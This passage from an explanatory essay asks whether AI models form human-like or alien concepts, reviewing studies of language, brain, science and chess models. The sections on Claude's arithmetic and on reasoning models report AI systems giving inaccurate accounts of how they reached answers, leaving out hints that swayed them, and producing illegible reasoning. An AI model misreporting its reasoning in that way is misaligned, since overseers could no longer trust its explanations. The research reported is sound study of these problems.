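Agreement was much weaker within categories. The researchers measured how close words such as "robin" and "penguin" were to "bird" in each model, and compared the order with people's ratings of how typical each bird is. In the first layer, the rank correlation was below 0.15 for most of the models that predict the next token, compared with 0.38 for BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. Recent models with up to 72 billion weights didn't close the gap. But a model's later layers could work out that robins are typical birds from other information, even if the model doesn't store this as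 a distance between two words.

Shani and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from a formula that adds two costs of sorting items X into categories C:

cost = I(X; C) + average squared distance from each item to the centre of its category.

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. The second measures how spread out each category is in the space of the model's internal numbers. The models' groups always scored lower, meaning better, on this measure than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress information aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve useful detail.

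The comparison favours the models from the start, because k-means searches for groups that make the second term small. Suppose a network places a robin at 0 along some line, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 6, a trout at 7 and a cod at 8. People group the three birds together and the two fish together, but k-means puts the penguin with the fish. Both groupings have sets of three and two, so the first term is 0.97 bits for each. The second term is 4.23 for the human categories and 0.50 for the k-means groups, which brings the totals to 5.20 and 1.47, where lower is better. The network itself may never use the k-means groups, since the researchers' algorithm found them.

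Human categories can also look efficient if we measure distances as people perceive them. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a method that treats each colour as a small cloud of similar colours, whose width reflects how well people can tell them apart. Researchers then measure how much of this information about colour a vocabulary preserves for its size. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues used the method in 2018 and found that the colour words of many languages come close to the theoretical optimum. The weak match on typicality is therefore better evidence of divergence than the compression result.

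### Predicting words better than readers do

People read more slowly when a word surprises them. Psychologists can estimate this surprise from a language model's log loss on the word, which they call surprisal. Early studies found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal predicted reading times, as *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) recounts.

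The trend reverses for larger models. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how well 17 models from three families predicted human reading times. They used the reading times of 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time, and the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. Within every family, each larger model predicted the reading times less well than the next smaller one.

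The larger models underestimated reading times especially for names, and for nouns and adjectives in general. Suppose an editorial mentions an obscure minister. A model trained on hundreds of articles about him might give his surname a probability of 0.9 after his first name, for a surprisal of 0.15 bits. A reader who gives it a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 6.64 bits and slows down. The model has learned a fact the reader doesn't know, but both may have the same concept of a minister.

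Later work mostly confirmed the reversal. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and that their predictions then move away from human expectations. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that the reversal still appears when the test passages are removed from the training data, so it isn't simply the result of models remembering those passages. The paper also attributes part of the effect to rare words, for which large models learn associations that readers don't have.

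But large models may contain more human-like predictions in their earlier layers. A model's final step turns its internal numbers into word probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) applied this step to the numbers in each earlier layer of 21 models and compared the resulting predictions with 15 sets of human data. The best layers of large models predicted human responses at least as well as small models did.

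Which layers best matched people depended on the task. When people read stories one word at a time, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of their reading times over three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. When people had to choose each next word of the same stories from two options, the last fifth improved predictions about twenty times as much as the first. Choosing a word takes longer than reading one, so later layers seem to correspond to slower, more thorough processing. If so, a large model's later layers add better next-word predictions without replacing the human-like ones from earlier layers.

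The size of this effect is uncertain. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that the analysis picks the best layer separately for each set of data and tests it on the same data. The models had between 6 and 64 layers, so the deeper ones had more chances to match by luck, a problem that also affects comparisons between pairs of networks. But *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) supports part of the result. In five languages, the internal numbers in early layers predicted people's first glances at a word better than surprisal did, though surprisal better predicted the total time they spent on it.

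Reading times are mainly evidence about how well a model predicts text. Better models assign high probability to some words that people still find surprising, which follows almost directly from the models' lower loss. A different experiment would be needed to test whether they also organise concepts differently from people.

### Outgrowing the language network

The brain's language network is a set of areas, mostly on the left side, that respond to spoken and written language. To compare it with a model, researchers usually scan people's brains as they read or listen, then predict the brain activity from the model's internal numbers using a linear formula, as in the studies of monkeys' neurons.

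In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tracked this match during training. According to the project's poster, *The LLM Language Network*, they used five sets of brain recordings and examined 34 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) for models of eight sizes, over about 300 billion tokens. The match peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined while the models continued to improve.

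The match followed the models' grasp of grammar more closely than their knowledge of the world or their reasoning. This makes sense if the language network mainly handles language itself. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) calls knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns formal competence, and notes that the network responds to grammatical structure even in sentences made of nonsense words. If a model goes on to learn chemistry, its new knowledge would have no counterpart in this network, but people also use other parts of the brain for chemistry. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model's concepts have become unlike ours.

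Other studies disagree about whether larger models match the brain better. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to match it better. One of those studies found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, match the brain nearly as well as those trained on billions. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion weights matched the brain as well as those with 7 to 14 billion.

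Some of the apparent benefit of size is probably an artefact. A linear formula with more inputs can often fit brain activity better, even if the inputs come from an untrained network. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) corrects for this by measuring how much a trained model adds to an untrained one with the same design. After this correction, larger models predicted both brain activity and reading times less well than smaller ones. Wide networks cause a similar problem for centred kernel alignment.

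### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a useful case because everyone agrees on the answers, so people and a model can differ only in how they reach them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. The researchers built a simplified copy of the model out of features, units that each respond to a recognisable kind of input, and tracked which features influenced the answer.

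To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once:

1. One path uses the rough sizes of the numbers and estimates that the sum is around 92.
2. The other uses only the last digits. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activate features for "a sum ending in 5".
3. Later features combine the two results. The number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

This works as long as the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, because numbers that end in the same digit are at least 10 apart. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

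The two methods probably come from different parts of the training data. Training on text that contains sums rewards a model for getting the answer by any method its layers can compute, while training on people's explanations of sums rewards it for producing the usual explanation. The loss doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation.

The model uses familiar concepts in an unfamiliar procedure. People also estimate sums and check last digits, and we can explain the whole procedure in a few sentences. The last-digit features are also general enough to count as concepts, since the model used them in cases that don't look like sums, such as predicting the year of a journal article from its volume number. The example shows that a model's own description can be a poor guide to how it works, but not that the model uses anything we can't understand.

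We should also expect the successful examples to be understandable, because the researchers could describe only the mechanisms they managed to interpret. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The other cases might involve concepts that people lack, or the method might have failed for more ordinary reasons.

### Rewarding answers instead of imitation

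Many recent models get further training that weakens the link with human text. A model writes out its reasoning for a problem in mathematics or programming, and a program checks only the final answer. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that succeeded. Reasoning that reaches the correct answer earns the same reward whether or not a person could follow it. Because the model is now trained to reach correct answers instead of predicting a person's next word, this stage might show what models do when they no longer have to imitate us.

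An experiment with small models suggests that the training signal could affect how well a model's representations match human brain activity. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared two networks that learned an artificial language, Brocanto2. One learned to predict the next word, and the other was rewarded for correctly judging whether sentences were grammatical. The first network's representations matched brain activity in both of its layers. The second judged sentences accurately, but its representations showed no significant match. However, making a single judgement requires much less than predicting every word, so the second network may have learned a narrower task rather than a different way of representing the language.

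Large models have usually read trillions of words before anyone rewards them for correct answers, so we might expect the rewards to have a smaller effect. Studdiford and colleagues included a few models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. After training on checked answers, the 13-billion-weight OLMo model's human-similarity score rose slightly, from 0.406 to 0.414, while the 7-billion-weight version's fell from 0.357 to 0.241. Their summary also reports a rise for a Llama model, but their full ranking lists that score under a differently trained version. The two OLMo scores moved in opposite directions, so they aren't enough to establish a trend.

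### Can people still read the reasoning?

The effect on written reasoning is clearer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct answers and use of a required format, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning became hard to read and switched between languages. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made performance slightly worse.

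Someone who reads both languages could follow a model that mixes them, so mixing languages doesn't mean that the model has alien concepts. But in September 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they often couldn't make sense of how OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in its reasoning. The words might have acquired new meanings that helped the model solve problems, or using them might have been a habit that training never removed because it did no harm.

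Arun Jose tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). He compared 14 reasoning models, and all except the Claude models produced passages that made little sense, often followed by a clear final answer. Harder questions led to less readable reasoning. When he made a model answer using only the readable parts, its accuracy fell by about half, so the unreadable parts seemed to help. But when a model answered the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to succeed. The unreadable text may therefore be a mix of useful reasoning and noise.

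Reasoning can also be easy to read and still leave out what determined the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Further training on checked answers made Claude mention the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The models could have put a professor's opinion into words, so a lack of shared concepts doesn't explain why they left it out.

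### Putting internal states into words

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, 2025) tests more directly whether a model can name what it represents. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal numbers that a word produced in a model, then added that pattern to the model's internal numbers during an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

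With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one, so it wasn't just guessing. The model could therefore sometimes put into words an internal pattern that the conversation gave no clue to. The failures are harder to interpret, because an injected pattern may be too weak to notice or so strong that it disrupts the rest of the model's processing.

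Lindsey made every pattern from a word, so each stood for something people could already name. To look for concepts without names, researchers would have to start from patterns that a network produces by itself and that nobody has managed to label. They could then test whether people can learn to predict when such a pattern will occur.

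## What do models trained on scientific data discover?

A language model has to learn human concepts because it predicts people's words. A model of molecules might instead predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, which comes from a measurement or a simulation and doesn't depend on what chemists call the molecule. If the model still develops concepts like the chemists' own, it is less likely to have copied them.

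People influence what these models learn. They choose which substances to include and how to describe them, for example as a list of atomic positions or in a notation that writes ethanol as CCO. Many of the energies used as ground truth come from density functional theory, an approximate way of simulating how electrons behave, so a model that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce the approximation's errors.

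### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models. Most took 3D atomic positions, chemical notation, or protein sequences or structures as input, and a few were general language models. The researchers gave the models tens of thousands of structures and recorded the numbers in each model's last hidden layer. Their main measure of similarity was a version of centred kernel alignment (CKA) that counts only structures that are close neighbours in both models. They didn't search for the best-matching pair of layers, a practice that can inflate similarity scores.

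Models that read chemical notation agreed more closely with models that took atomic positions than image models did with language models in the study by Huh and colleagues. One reason is that the small molecules in this test were all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so their shapes could mostly be inferred from the notation. Agreement between models of protein sequence and models of protein structure was nearly twice as high as between the two kinds of small-molecule model, which makes sense because a protein's sequence largely determines how it folds.

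The study's main evidence for convergence is that materials models that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. Different simulations assign different baseline energies to the elements, so the researchers had to correct for this before comparing the models' accuracy. They fitted a linear formula that predicted the energy from the number of atoms of each element, subtracted its predictions, and measured each model's errors on what remained.

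Shared training data could explain part of this trend. UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, the collection of materials that the researchers used to measure accuracy. Other models trained on OMat24 would tend to do well on it, and they would also resemble UMA because they were trained on the same examples. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same design. The trend also appeared among models of the same design and training data as they grew larger, which is better evidence, although each group has only a few members. An earlier version of the study, also called *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, covered 49 models and reported only "some hint" of convergence.

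MACE-OFF didn't fit the trend. It predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but represented them differently from the other accurate models. The researchers suggest that it had specialised, because on a more varied set of molecules it did much worse than the model that the others resembled. This fits the argument that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

### Agreement without accuracy

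The results were very different for large molecules unlike anything most of the models had seen in training. Nearly all the models made large errors, yet their representations contained almost the same information.

To measure this, Edamadaka and colleagues used information imbalance, which takes each item's nearest neighbour in one representation and finds where that neighbour ranks by closeness in the other. Suppose one representation of cities records latitude and longitude, and another records only latitude. Cities that are close together in the first are also close in the second. But Madrid and New York have almost the same latitude and are an ocean apart, so neighbours in the second may be far apart in the first. The first representation therefore contains the information in the second, but not the other way round.

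On familiar materials, the weaker models each held different information. On the unfamiliar molecules, all the models had lost most of the detail, so the molecules one model treated as similar were a good predictor of those the others did. Models with the same design were now the most alike. Models can agree because they rely on the same superficial features, so their agreement is evidence about the world only if they also predict well.

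Edamadaka and colleagues compared models with one another, so their study doesn't show whether any model recovered scientists' concepts. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* gives more direct evidence. It describes seven separately trained models of materials whose representations all organised the elements by the trends of the periodic table, so these models recovered a concept that chemists already had. The atomic numbers of sodium and potassium, 11 and 19, are no sign by themselves that the two elements behave alike, but a model that has to predict energies benefits from treating them similarly.

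Convergence may extend to astronomy too. *The Platonic Universe* (Duraphe, Smith and colleagues) compared models using images and spectra of galaxies and found that larger models generally agreed more with each other. Again, this agreement doesn't show whether the models represent galaxies as astronomers do.

### Predicting orbits without forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

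F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also comes to rely on this force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

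To test whether the network relied on forces, which a probe couldn't have shown, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on new tasks and examined how it generalised from a few examples. In 100 small artificial tasks, the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that already relied on these quantities should give similar answers for solar systems in similar states. This network's answers often differed for such systems, and it often gave similar answers for systems in different states.

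They then trained it to predict the force itself. For our own solar system they provided 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

and another was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

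Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it used separate rules of thumb for different samples. It had not learned Newton's concept or any other general one in its place. The strange formulas aren't evidence of an alien theory of gravity, because the search program always returns some formula, even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

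The test was also hard because the orbits contain almost no information about a planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's law. When we divide the force on a planet by its mass to get its acceleration, the mass cancels out, so a heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path around a much heavier sun. The missing masses could explain some of the errors in the larger test, but not the formulas that left out distance. In the test on our own solar system, the examples of true forces could have made up for the missing masses, but the predictions were still poor.

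### Why the force was optional

Predictive pressure explains how the network could do so well without the force. Let X be the positions the network has already seen, Y the next position and A the sun's pull on the planet per unit of mass. If X is precise and long enough to determine the orbit, it also determines A, so

I(Y; A|X) = 0.

Knowing the pull then can't improve the best possible prediction. It can only make that prediction easier to compute, and a model can also compute it by working out the ellipse and continuing along it.

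Physicists need the force because they have other things to predict. The same law covers falling apples, tides and the pull of one planet on another. Urbain Le Verrier used it to calculate where an unseen planet must be disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. He couldn't have calculated this from Kepler's ellipses alone. Vafa and colleagues left out the attraction between planets because it was so small, so their network's data included no case in which ellipses fail.

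They found a simpler example of the same thing in networks that learned to predict moves left and right along a line with five positions. Moving left is impossible at the left end and moving right is impossible at the right end, but both moves are allowed in the three middle positions. When the researchers trained the networks on new tasks, they tended to treat positions with the same allowed moves alike. The first task had rewarded the networks for knowing which moves were possible, which didn't always require knowing the exact position.

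### Kepler's variables or Newton's

Different training choices can lead a network to the variables physicists use. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the first network's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens didn't indicate which intervals were adjacent, so the network had to learn from the orbits that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' representations with an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances and the forces that depend on them.

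Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to correct small errors before they built up. These networks predicted orbits better than ones that used tokens, but they still didn't represent the force precisely when they could see a long stretch of the orbit. The researchers then varied how many past positions the networks could see. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from the networks (R²):

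| Quantity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, a network can hardly avoid computing the force. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull there is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). It actually goes to (0.980, 0.199), which is closer to the sun along the first coordinate by 0.040, the pull multiplied by 0.2². In these simulations every planet had the same sun and the planet's mass played no part, so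 force and acceleration were the same.

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to all of them, which makes it less sensitive to noise in any one position. In this experiment, the networks given more of the orbit made more accurate predictions, and they used Kepler's concepts rather than Newton's. Both sets of concepts are human, so neither kind of network is evidence of alien ones. The two sets are also closely related, because the strength of the sun's pull and a planet's position and velocity at one moment determine the whole ellipse.

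Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's concepts would cope better with situations outside its training data. They limited the networks to two positions because they knew Newton's equations need only two. Vafa and colleagues likewise cite earlier work in which a specially designed network recovered the law of gravity from orbits. A scientist studying something nobody understands wouldn't know which limits to impose or which quantities to probe for.

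### Variables from a video

*Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on videos of moving objects without giving them a list of the variables that describe the motion. One object was a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first. Each video frame contains 49,152 numbers, while physicists describe the pendulum's state with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm.

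The first network took two frames and predicted the next two, passing the information through a much narrower middle layer. The researchers then estimated how many independent variables that layer contained. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of points inside. On a surface the number rises fourfold, and in four dimensions sixteenfold. For the double pendulum, the estimate was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), where the team worked. The researchers rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so the result relied partly on knowledge of physics. A second network then compressed the middle layer into four variables, from which the first could still predict the video.

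Two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it again found four variables, but different ones. Columbia Engineering presented this as a sign that there are alternative ways to describe the universe.

The experiment is better evidence of recoding than of new physics. Any invertible recoding of the four standard variables describes the pendulum equally well, so a network will probably learn an unfamiliar one if nothing in its training favours a particular choice. If nature had pushed the network towards a privileged set, we would expect it to find that set every time. Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to calculate the standard variables from the new ones. Its errors were about 10° for the angles and about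 90 and 130 degrees per second for the angular velocities. The new variables therefore contained much of the standard information, but not in a form that was easy to read precisely.

Some plausible alternative descriptions leave out information. Chen and colleagues suggest that we could describe a single pendulum by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its angle and angular velocity. But these energies are the same whichever side the arm is on and whichever way it is swinging, so we would also have to record both.

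Later work made the variables more orderly by constraining their form. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that the variables were highly disorganised without such constraints and followed smoother paths when training encouraged smoothness. The method in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) estimated 4.02 variables for the double pendulum, compared with 3.52 when the paper reran the original method. For a single pendulum, one of the new method's variables fell steadily as the arm's angle rose, but the paper notes that its variables don't directly correspond to the standard ones. As with the orbits, training for accurate prediction alone didn't produce the physicists' variables, and an extra constraint brought the network closer to them.

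Chen and colleagues also applied their method to systems where nobody knows the right number of variables. It found eight for a lava lamp, eight for an inflatable dancing figure and 24 for a fire. The model may have gone beyond what scientists know here, but a number of variables isn't yet a concept that anyone can use. Someone would have to work out what the variables mean, or at least show that they help to predict something other than the video.

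### Features of genomes and proteins

Biology is a better place to look for unknown concepts, because biologists have explained only part of what DNA and proteins do. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, without gene labels. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from one of Evo 2's layers (*Interpreting Evo 2*).

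Several of Evo 2's features matched structures biologists already knew. The preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* lists features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out, and for places where proteins attach to DNA. Another feature responds to prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Evo 2 seems to have learned these concepts from sequences alone.

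*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, independently tested the feature on many genomes and found that it matched prophages only partially. In some genomes it picked out the prophages cleanly, but in others it was noisy or responded to DNA that wasn't part of a prophage. After further processing, its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations. The feature may be a noisy version of the biologists' concept, or it may track something that many prophages share with other DNA, which would make it a different concept. The score doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

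The method used to label a protein model's features can easily make them all look familiar. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from ESMC, a model that Biohub (2026) released as part of what it calls a world model of protein biology. OpenAI's GPT-5 described every feature and sorted them into 14 categories. Eleven of these, including binding sites, structural motifs and parts that sit in cell membranes, cover over 98% of the features. But a language model describes features using concepts from the biology it has read. It might describe a feature that biologists have no word for as an odd sort of binding site, so the lack of unfamiliar features in the list is weak evidence that ESMC has none.

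Comparing a model's features with a catalogue can make known patterns look new, because the catalogue may be incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that in 2025 one standard database contained only about 350 motifs, which are short patterns with a known function. A feature that matches none of them could be a discovery, a known pattern missing from the database, or an accident of training.

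Researchers can also compare protein models with known structures by examining attention weights, which determine how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of the field, reports that in the clearest cases 63% of the strongest weights linked amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. These models were trained on sequences, not folded shapes, so they had recovered a good deal about structure. The review cautions that this is a correlation, and that the models might not use structure to make their predictions.

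A protein model may have learned something new to biologists about nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Nanobodies that stay folded at high temperatures are more useful as drugs and laboratory tools. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* extracted features from a model trained to predict the temperature at which a nanobody unfolds. Some features linked to high stability corresponded to known causes, such as chemical bonds that tie two parts of the protein chain together. Others corresponded to amino acids whose role in stability nobody had described.

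Researchers can test whether these amino acids stabilise the nanobody by replacing them and measuring whether it unfolds at a lower temperature. If it does, the model will have extended what biologists know about nanobodies, but it won't necessarily have given them a new concept, because they already have the concept of an amino acid that stabilises a protein. A new concept would have to explain why those amino acids stabilise the nanobody, or predict which ones will stabilise proteins the model has never seen.

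## What concepts do machines use in games where they beat people?

When a model of DNA contains an unfamiliar feature, biologists can't easily tell whether it is a discovery or an accident, because they don't know the right answer. This is easier to judge in board games, where the rules determine who wins, so researchers can check whether an unfamiliar idea helps a program win. Players have also named many concepts over the centuries, which gives researchers a long list to look for.

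Some of the strongest game-playing programs learned without human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each next move and an estimate of how the game will end. A search program uses these to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimate towards the actual result. People supplied the rules and an input format that lists which piece stands on which square, but they did not specify what makes a position good.

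### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Some of the concepts were simple, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Others, such as king safety, came from the formulas that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions. The researchers fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for each of the 20 layers in the network's main body, at many stages of training.

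The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes, which are simple models trained to predict chess concepts from the network's activations. For many concepts, the probes were inaccurate until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then quickly improved. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose through the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. The probes could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75. They did much worse on the raw input and on an untrained network, so training had made the concepts easier to detect.

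AlphaZero also learned piece values close to the ones people use. McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted its estimate of the game's result from the difference between the two players' counts of each piece. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the conventional values, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. The number and value of the pieces affected AlphaZero's estimate early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later.

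The probes failed on some concepts, many of which concerned pawns, such as how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as a player's bishop. The method may partly explain these failures, because it pushed each probe to use only a few of the network's numbers, and there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

For a few other concepts, such as Stockfish's score for threats, the linear probe's accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell. Its accuracy on threats also rose at first as AlphaZero grew stronger, but later fell. The network may use a count of threats as a step towards something else and then discard it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. It may also weigh threats differently from Stockfish, whose score is only one program's version of a vague human idea.

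AlphaZero's evaluation of a position can differ from Stockfish's even if both use the same concept of a good position, because the two programs seem to divide the work differently between evaluation and search. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network to predict Stockfish's overall score, and examined the positions where the prediction was furthest off. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation formula can leave out this capture because Stockfish's search follows exchanges further. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for the capture.

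Only a few of the probes became less accurate late in training. Most should have if stronger networks moved away from human concepts, as the end of Olah's curve suggests. The result is good evidence that a learner can become very strong without losing human concepts, even when it has no human games to imitate. It doesn't show how many other concepts AlphaZero gained during training.

Separate training runs produced similar concepts but not always the same move preferences. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of 86–89%, and the other two gave the other reply 89–93%. When the results of games hardly favour either option, chance events in training may determine which one becomes dominant.

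### Do the later layers become alien?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reached a bolder conclusion about a different program, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, including knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's half) and control of the centre.

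Accuracy reached 85% in the early layers but had fallen to 50–65% by layer 15. Guessing would score 50%. Lomasov and colleagues concluded that the early layers represent positions much as people do, while the deeper ones drift towards "alien representations".

A simpler explanation is that the late layers prepare the output. Two of the three kinds of probe read the network's numbers only at the token for the move it is rating. If the move is good because it puts a knight on an outpost, the network can take this into account, then drop the outpost and keep only the rating. The last layer of the transformers Shai and colleagues trained could likewise drop whatever the next token didn't depend on.

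The third kind of probe, which used all the tokens, showed a similar decline, so the concepts probably hadn't just moved to another token. But this probe was weak throughout, with only 57–67% accuracy on ordinary chess positions.

Researchers could test the two explanations against each other. If the late layers contain alien concepts, researchers should find variables in them that apply to many positions, affect the choice of move and match no human concept. If the late layers only prepare the output, the network's ratings of the moves should predict most of what those layers contain. Lomasov and colleagues didn't test either prediction, and failing to find six human concepts in a layer doesn't show what the layer contains instead.

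Results from AlphaZero also count against a general drift. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested concepts from the same collection of chess positions in four of its late layers, some of which serve only to choose a move or estimate the result. For each concept, they found a direction in the network's internal numbers along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it. This held for 90–92% of test comparisons. The measure and the network are both different, so we can't compare the percentages directly, but human concepts can evidently remain readable close to the output of a very strong program.

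Schut and colleagues also shifted AlphaZero's internal numbers slightly towards a concept, and its network then solved more puzzles about it. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept, which a successful probe can't establish.

Comparing the layers of one network isn't the same as comparing weaker and stronger players, because the late layers depend on the early ones and the program's strength comes from both. To show that programs become less human as they improve, researchers would have to compare the same layers across several stages of training, as McGrath and colleagues did.

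Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the program had learned general concepts or memorised familiar patterns. They collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. They fitted the probes on ordinary chess, tested them on these positions and reported that accuracy dropped by 10–20%. Their table shows smaller drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging 7.6.

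They took this drop as a sign of memorisation. The program also plays Chess960 closer to an amateur's level, so its knowledge clearly depends partly on familiar positions. But the probes were also trained on ordinary chess, so some of the drop could come from the probes failing rather than the program. Training the probes on Chess960 instead didn't help on average, though 240 positions are very few to learn from.

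### Teaching grandmasters

A probe for human concepts can't find concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), a later version of their study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues therefore started from AlphaZero's decisions. They chose positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

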